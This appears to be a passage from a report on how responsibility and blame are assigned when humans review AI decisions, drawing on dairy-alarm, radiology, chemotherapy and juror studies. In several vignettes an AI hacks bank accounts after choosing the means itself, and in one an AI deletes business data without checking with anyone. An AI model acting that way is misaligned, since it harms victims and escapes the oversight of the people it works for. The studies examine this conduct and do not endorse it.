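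The operator can obey an alert or climb up to look inside, which takes about 15 minutes. Flushing a container that still holds milk costs an average of 5,040 shekels, and an unnecessary check costs 750. Operators estimated that they could tell whether a container was empty about 90% of the time without the sensor.

Suppose an alert sounds but the operator believes that the container still holds milk. The alerts are so reliable that there is still a 99.775% chance that it is empty. The expected costs are

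$$\text{flush: } 0.00225 \times 5{,}040 \approx 11 \text{ shekels}$$

$$\text{check: } 0.99775 \times 750 \approx 748 \text{ shekels}$$

Flushing is better even when the operator has doubts, so the best policy is always to obey the alert. The alert then completely determines what the operator does, so $H(X\mid Y)$ is 0 and the operator has no causal responsibility by this measure, even when they press the button and ruin a container of milk.

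Douer and colleagues described such a mistake to five people at the factory. The only control-room operator among them thought the operator in the story had little responsibility, while the other four held him mostly or fully responsible. The researchers call this evidence anecdotal because it comes from only five people.

One of the four, a shift supervisor, reasonably objected that the operator in the story could have called the supervisor who had filled the container half an hour earlier. The calculation leaves out this option. Calling about every alert would be impractical, since the factory has roughly 3,900 alerts for each false one, and preventing a loss of 5,040 shekels that rarely would save only about 1.3 shekels a call. But a full container lasts about four hours on average, so an alert after half an hour is suspicious. If the control-room display had shown when each container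 was last filled, the operator could have seen this without calling anyone. The 99.775% is an average over all the occasions when an operator has doubts, so it wouldn't apply to an operator who knew that the container had just been filled. Before blaming the operator, the factory should therefore ask why the display didn't show the filling time.

The dairy alarm is a detection alert with an excellent record. An AI's guess on a flagged case is usually much less reliable. If always following that guess were the best policy, the office would have little reason to send flagged cases for review.

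### How well the model predicts behaviour

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested the model on students, 60 in one experiment and 30 in another. Participants played factory inspectors who judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. A red or green light showed whether the software classified the item as defective. The researchers varied how easy the rectangles were to judge and how accurate the software was. In the second experiment, they also compared two kinds of software. One weighed errors the same way as the participants' scoring, and the other raised many more false alarms to avoid missing defects.

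| Participant's ability | Software | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Low | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| High | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| High | Accurate | 47% | 60% |
| Low (second experiment) | Accurate, same priorities | 12% | 43% |
| Low (second experiment) | Accurate, different priorities | 73% | 85% |

The correlation between predicted and measured responsibility was 0.98, based on only six group averages. A high correlation means that the model ranked the situations in roughly the right order, but its figures could still be wrong. In these data, measured responsibility rose by only about 6 percentage points for every 10-point rise in predicted responsibility.

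The largest errors came when participants with low ability used accurate software that shared their priorities. They should have relied on it almost completely, but they overestimated their own ability and often overruled it. In the first experiment, this group would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and following the light. A person can therefore increase their causal responsibility by making worse decisions, so an office shouldn't aim for a high score.

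Participants also rated their own contribution, and these ratings correlated with measured responsibility at 0.943, again across six averages. The ratings seemed to depend more on how good participants thought the software was than on how much they had contributed. If an investigator asks a reviewer "How much of this decision was yours?", the answer may partly reflect the reviewer's opinion of the software. Unlike many reviewers, these students also learned after every decision whether they had been right.

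### Judging a single decision

An average over many decisions can't show whether a particular decision was at fault. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) illustrate this problem with the case of the Swiss bank UBS, which reported losses of more than $2 billion from unauthorised trading in 2011. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on an earlier warning from its risk systems, and its chief executive and two other senior managers resigned. Douer and Meyer question whether people should always resign after ignoring a correct warning, since many warning systems also produce a lot of false alarms.

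They propose two measures for a single event. The first compares how much the person's own observations and the software's information contributed to the belief on which a rational person would have acted. The second is how reasonable the person's action was, given everything they knew:

$$\text{Reasonableness} = \frac{e^{U(\text{chosen action})}}{e^{U(\text{best action})}}$$

$U$ is the expected value of an action at the time of the decision. Choosing the best action scores 1, and choosing a much worse one scores close to 0.

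Their worked example can be put in terms of a scan. Suppose 20% of such scans show a tumour. The AI reports one, which on its own would make the chance of a tumour about 72%. The doctor sees strong signs that the tissue is normal, which on their own would make it 1%. Combining the two correctly gives 8%. A right answer is worth +10, a false alarm −10 and a missed tumour −20, so the expected values are

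$$U(\text{report a tumour}) = 0.08(10) + 0.92(-10) = -8.4$$

$$U(\text{report normal}) = 0.08(-20) + 0.92(10) = 7.6$$

The doctor overrules a correct AI and reports the scan as normal, and there turns out to be a tumour. By the first measure, 79% of the information behind the decision came from the doctor's own observations. The decision still gets the full score of 1 for reasonableness. About 8 in every 100 decisions like this will be wrong, even if the doctor makes each one perfectly.

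This is a strong argument against holding the reviewer responsible for every flagged error, but it depends on the values in the calculation. If a missed tumour counted as −250 instead of −20, reporting a tumour would have been the better choice and the doctor's decision would have scored only about 0.09. Unless a hospital decides in advance how much worse it is to miss a tumour than to raise a false alarm, it could clear or blame the doctor by choosing the values afterwards.

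Scores below 1 also depend on the units used for the values. In the original example, reporting a tumour scores almost 0. If the hospital divided all the values by ten, the same action would score 0.20, although nothing about the case had changed. The measure is therefore safer for identifying the best action than for comparing how unreasonable two bad decisions were. The investigator also has to estimate what the doctor saw and how strong that evidence was, which is difficult without a record made at the time.

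### The records to keep

Most of these questions are impossible to answer if the office stores only the final decision and the name of the person who approved it.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The AI's answer, confidence score and version | Whether the AI was unsure, and whether the developer knew of similar errors |
| The threshold, who set it and why | Whether a different threshold would have sent the case to a reviewer |
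| The exact message and files shown to the reviewer | Whether the reviewer had the facts, or a guess that misled them |
| The reviewer's first answer, if they gave one before seeing the guess | Whether the AI changed a correct answer |
| The options available and the reviewer's reasons | Whether the reviewer could have acted differently, and what they took into account |
| The time available as well as the time taken | Whether the reviewer was careless or rushed |
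| The number and mix of cases that day, and any breaks | Whether workload or tiredness could explain the error |

The office needs the first two records for every case, including the unflagged ones. Otherwise it will have detailed evidence about the reviewer's 25 errors and almost none about the AI's 27, and investigators will concentrate on the reviewer. It may also need to keep the records much longer than the AI Act's usual six months, since a missed tumour can go undiscovered for years.

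If an AI agent tries an action more than once, the office should record each attempt separately. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that circumstances may change between attempts, so what looks like a repeated mistake may have been a new decision in a different situation. The guide also recommends that a finding of responsibility identify the decisive step and include enough evidence for someone else to challenge it.

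The time the reviewer had available is probably the easiest of these records to overlook, because software usually logs only the time taken. As a result, a reviewer who spent 30 seconds on a scan looks careless even if the hospital allowed only 30 seconds.

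## How jurors and the public assign blame

Jurors, patients and newspaper readers seldom see records this detailed. They usually know that someone suffered harm and roughly what the person and the software each did. Researchers mostly study their judgements with *vignettes*, short invented cases that participants assess as if they were on a jury.

### Missing what the AI found

Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues have run experiments on how jurors judge radiologists who work with AI. One experiment, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, presented more than 1,300 people with two lawsuits. In the first, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and in the second, an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. The control version didn't mention AI. In the other versions, an AI had either found what the radiologist missed or missed it too, and some participants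 also learned how often the AI made mistakes. In *Fault Lines*, Garris (2025) gives these results for the brain bleed.

| Version | Participants who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants saw its error rate | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time, but participants judged the radiologist much more harshly when the AI had got it right. An AI that made the same mistake helped the radiologist only slightly, unless participants also saw its *false omission rate*, the share of its all-clears that are wrong. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic until someone shows them that it makes mistakes. Seeing the error rate may also have led participants to think that some bleeds are hard to see.

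Hindsight makes the radiologist's position worse. Suppose a radiologist dismisses ten AI alerts, nine of which are false alarms. The nine correct dismissals never reach a court, so a jury sees only the tenth. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin's remark that once someone points out an abnormality, jurors can see it for themselves and find it hard to excuse a trained radiologist who didn't. If an AI marked the abnormality, the plaintiff can also argue that the radiologist was alerted to it in time.

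### One reading or two

The second experiment varied the radiologist's routine. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2026) gave 282 people a case about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly marked the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage.

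In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the same radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. Of the 142 participants given the single-reading version, 106 (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of the 140 (53%) given the two-reading version. The difference is 22 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 11 to 33. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the single-reading group as "almost 50%" more likely to side with the patient, but the figures give 41%.

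The radiologist who read the scan twice was wrong both times, even though the AI's correct warning was on the screen during the second reading. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that participants may have been more lenient toward this radiologist because the first reading showed independent judgement, whereas a single reading can look like passive deference to the machine. This explanation is odd, because the radiologist who read the scan once had also overruled the AI.

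The experiment changed both the number of readings and whether the radiologist formed a view before seeing the AI's result. If only forming a view first matters, a hospital could get the same protection by having radiologists record an answer before the AI's result appears and look again only when the two disagree. This would take less time and should also reduce anchoring. According to AJMC (2026), nobody yet knows whether a second reading would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality.

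### Would an uncertainty flag have the same effect?

In both experiments, the AI gave detection alerts with no indication of uncertainty, so the results don't apply directly to uncertainty flags.

A bare uncertainty flag gives the reviewer no correct answer to ignore, which should make a later mistake look less careless. It also shows jurors that the case was hard for the software, which might make them more sympathetic to the reviewer, as the error rate did. But a flag is written proof that the reviewer knew the case needed care. A lawyer could ask why they spent only thirty seconds on it or didn't call a colleague. I suspect a flag would make jurors pay more attention to how the reviewer worked, which would help a careful reviewer and hurt a rushed one, even if the hospital caused the rush. *The Clinician's Veto* found only a small increase in responsibility when the AI had been unsure,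 but its clinicians had agreed with the AI.

Adding the AI's guess brings the case closer to Bernstein's experiments. A reviewer who overrules a correct guess resembles the radiologist who dismissed the AI's finding, while one who accepts a wrong guess resembles the radiologist whose AI also missed the bleed. Participants judged the first radiologist much more harshly. A reviewer could therefore feel safer accepting a guess even if it is right only 60% of the time. Showing the 60% figure might reduce this pressure, since jurors would know how unreliable the guess was. Researchers could test this by adding a version of the brain-bleed case in which the AI reports that it can't decide.

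### Accepting advice that causes harm

The radiologists in Bernstein's study ignored an AI that was right. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) studied AI treatment advice in an experiment with 2,000 American adults. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. The later study included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

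In the vignette, a hospital's AI recommends either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one for a woman with ovarian cancer. Her physician accepts or rejects the advice, and the dose she receives harms her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

| Dose given | AI's advice | 1,202 American adults | 1,358 German adults | 248 German physicians |
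|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The same dose | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | The unusual dose | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | The same dose | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | The standard dose | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as "60.07", presumably a misprint.)

Among Americans, the AI's support added about 0.4 points whichever dose the physician gave. German physicians gave that support the most weight when the dose was unusual, while the German public gave it almost none in that case. All three groups rated the physician who rejected standard advice worst, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

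Accepting the AI's advice in this experiment led to harm, but participants still thought it was at least about as reasonable as rejecting the advice. Every average rating was above the midpoint of 4, however, so even the lowest-rated decision seemed fairly reasonable to them. The researchers also excluded nearly half of the American participants for failing attention checks or not finishing, which makes the sample less representative than it looks.

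### Blame for the hospital

Deferral leaves many decisions with no individual clinician to sue. *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that people held a hospital more responsible for an injury when an AI was involved than when a physician had acted alone, and said they would be more likely to complain or take legal action. These reactions were weaker when the physician had worked interactively with the AI.

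A hospital that lets software decide unflagged scans should probably expect the stronger reaction if the software misreads one. It is less clear how people would react to an error on a flagged scan, because an AI that hands over a case and takes no further part isn't working interactively with anyone.

The finding could also tempt hospitals to add a physician for appearance's sake. If people are less angry with the hospital when a physician takes part, it may be because they think the patient received better care, or simply because they have someone else to blame. If they are shifting blame, a physician with little control over the decision would be a moral crumple zone, taking blame that would otherwise fall on the hospital.

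### Reasons for blaming users, developers and machines

People readily blame AI. In the bail experiments by Lima and colleagues, each with 200 participants, people blamed AI and human advisers to a similar degree for the same advice, and did the same when the AI or human made the decision. But participants assigned the human more of the duties beforehand, such as protecting the defendant's rights. They seem to have blamed the AI for failing at a job they thought belonged more to a person. They also expected both the AI and the human to justify their decisions, which gives an office another reason to name someone who can justify its decisions.

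*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies, with 1,153 people, of why people assign blame. Blame for developers depended mostly on how unfair the AI's decision seemed, and blame for users more on how harmful it was. Neither unfairness nor harm had much effect on blame for the AI, which depended on whether participants thought a machine could be blamed at all. Those who did blamed it as much as they blamed the people involved.

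Simple explanations of the AI's decision didn't change how much participants blamed anyone. But when an explanation revealed that the AI had used race or gender, they blamed developers and users more, though not the AI. If people judge reviewers as they judge users, how much they blame a reviewer will depend partly on how badly the case turned out, which the reviewer may not have been able to influence.

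### Where the AI's share goes

A court can't make an AI pay, so any fault that jurors would assign to it has to fall on someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested who that would be by asking 199 Americans to each judge two of four cases involving generative AI, such as a leaked manuscript or a voice-cloning scam. Participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI itself. They then learned that an AI can't be legally at fault, and divided the fault again without it.

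About 36% of participants had assigned the AI some fault in at least one case. Three of them at first divided the fault for the leaked manuscript in the same way. One then gave the AI's whole share to the company, another increased everyone else's share in proportion, and the third changed the division completely.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
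| First participant, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second participant, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third participant, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

If the loss were $100,000 and the law reduced the victim's compensation by their share of the fault, the victim could claim $90,000 under the first participant's division and $75,000 under the third's. Nguyen and colleagues call this *blame leakage*. In 73% of the judgements that had blamed the AI, some of its share moved to the victim or user. In 27%, the victim or user received more blame than a proportional increase would have given them.

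The 73% figure counts any blame the company doesn't absorb as leakage, though the researchers don't insist that the company should absorb it all. The 27% figure is better evidence that removing the AI can make people judge a victim or user more harshly. The study uses "blame" to mean legal fault, so it doesn't show how people separate moral blame from payment. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work in which people held both developers and users responsible but expected developers to pay more.

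In a case where an AI deleted important business data, one participant assigned the AI 65% of the fault because it had done so "without checking with anyone first", and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Someone who thinks this way may blame an AI less if it asks for human review, but could then blame the person who answers the request.

### Who chose the means

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) tested how blame changes with the AI's freedom to choose. In the vignettes, an AI makes money by hacking into bank accounts. About 160 British and American participants each read one of three versions and rated the user and the AI separately on a scale from 0 to 100.

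| Version | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user asks for money, and the AI chooses hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Ratings of who caused the loss followed the same pattern. Blame depended heavily on who had chosen the hacking, but giving the AI control of the goal as well made almost no difference. In further experiments that swapped their roles, participants saw the human as more of a cause than the AI, even when both did the same thing. That fits the bank studies by Nyilasy and colleagues, in which people assigned an employee more responsibility when the employee worked with an AI than with a colleague. When the vignette included the AI's developer, participants saw the developer as a major cause and the user as less of a cause, but their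 view of the AI didn't change.

Asking for approval could move a case from the second version towards the first. If the AI asks whether it may hack the accounts and the user agrees, the user has knowingly accepted the means. Many real requests are less clear. Someone who approves "python3 setup.py" without knowing what the script does hasn't chosen the harm in the same way, although a juror who sees only a log entry marked "approved" might think they had. A vignette in which the user approves a vague request would show whether people notice the difference.

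### Playing safe

These findings give a reviewer selfish reasons to agree with the AI. Mock jurors punished radiologists for dismissing a correct AI finding, but were fairly tolerant of physicians who accepted harmful advice. Grayson Baird, who worked on the brain-bleed study, told Penn State that radiologists now risk too much by disagreeing with an AI, because a mistaken disagreement "will be used against you". He argues that patients then face the anxiety and discomfort of further tests, and that everyone pays more for healthcare.

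Suppose a radiologist disagrees with the AI about 100 scans, and the AI turns out to be right about 5 of them (invented figures). Ordering another test for all 100 patients would protect the radiologist in those 5 cases, but the other 95 patients would have a test that found nothing. This may still be good medicine. Most patients would probably want the test if they might be bleeding and were about to receive a blood thinner, but not if the possible abnormality was a harmless cyst. A hospital therefore can't identify defensive decisions just by counting tests.

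If an AI flags uncertainty without offering a guess, the reviewer can't defend a decision by pointing to the AI's answer, so a reviewer worried about blame is more likely to delay or pass the case on. For example, a benefits officer might ask a claimant for one more document that won't change the decision, because nobody gets into trouble for asking.

None of these experiments observed reviewers making such choices at work. The evidence that reviewers worry about blame is stronger. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast-imaging specialists in which more than 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. In a European survey, 41% of radiologists expected to take legal responsibility for harm from an AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. These surveys don't show whether worry about blame changes what radiologists do. Doctors who change their minds after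 seeing an AI's advice may be persuaded, careless or protecting themselves, and the rise in recalls in the Spanish screening study doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Some hospitals permanently store the AI's findings with the images. Investigators need these records, but when a radiologist has dismissed an alert that proved right, the stored alert can make a reasonable decision look negligent. Hospitals should therefore also record the AI's error rate and how many alerts the radiologist correctly dismissed, so that a jury can see the correct dismissals as well as the mistaken one.

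### From vignettes to verdicts

A vignette takes minutes to read and often ends with a single question. Xi and Shroff (2025) point out in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence (AI)* that participants in the *NEJM AI* study had fewer details than real jurors would. In an American malpractice trial, each side calls its own experts, and an expert who explained why the bleed was hard to see could matter more to jurors than the AI's alert.

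Jurors also have to agree with each other. The mock-jury experiment *Diverging Decisions?* recorded participants' views individually, then had them deliberate as a group and reach a verdict. The vignette studies reported only individual judgements. If 75% of individuals side with the patient, patients wouldn't necessarily win 75% of trials. Discussion could turn a large majority into an almost certain verdict, or one persuasive juror could change several minds.

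Tacconelli and colleagues acknowledge that there are too few real negligence cases involving medical AI to check the predictions against. The differences between versions of a vignette are probably a better guide than the percentages, because participants in every version lacked the same details. Even those differences could shrink in a long trial, where the AI's alert would be one piece of evidence among many.

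Most malpractice claims settle out of court, but jurors' likely reactions can still affect them, because lawyers who expect a jury to punish a radiologist for ignoring the AI will advise the hospital to pay more. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the brain-bleed study, says hospitals can use such findings when deciding whether to settle a claim, buy an AI product or change how their doctors use one.
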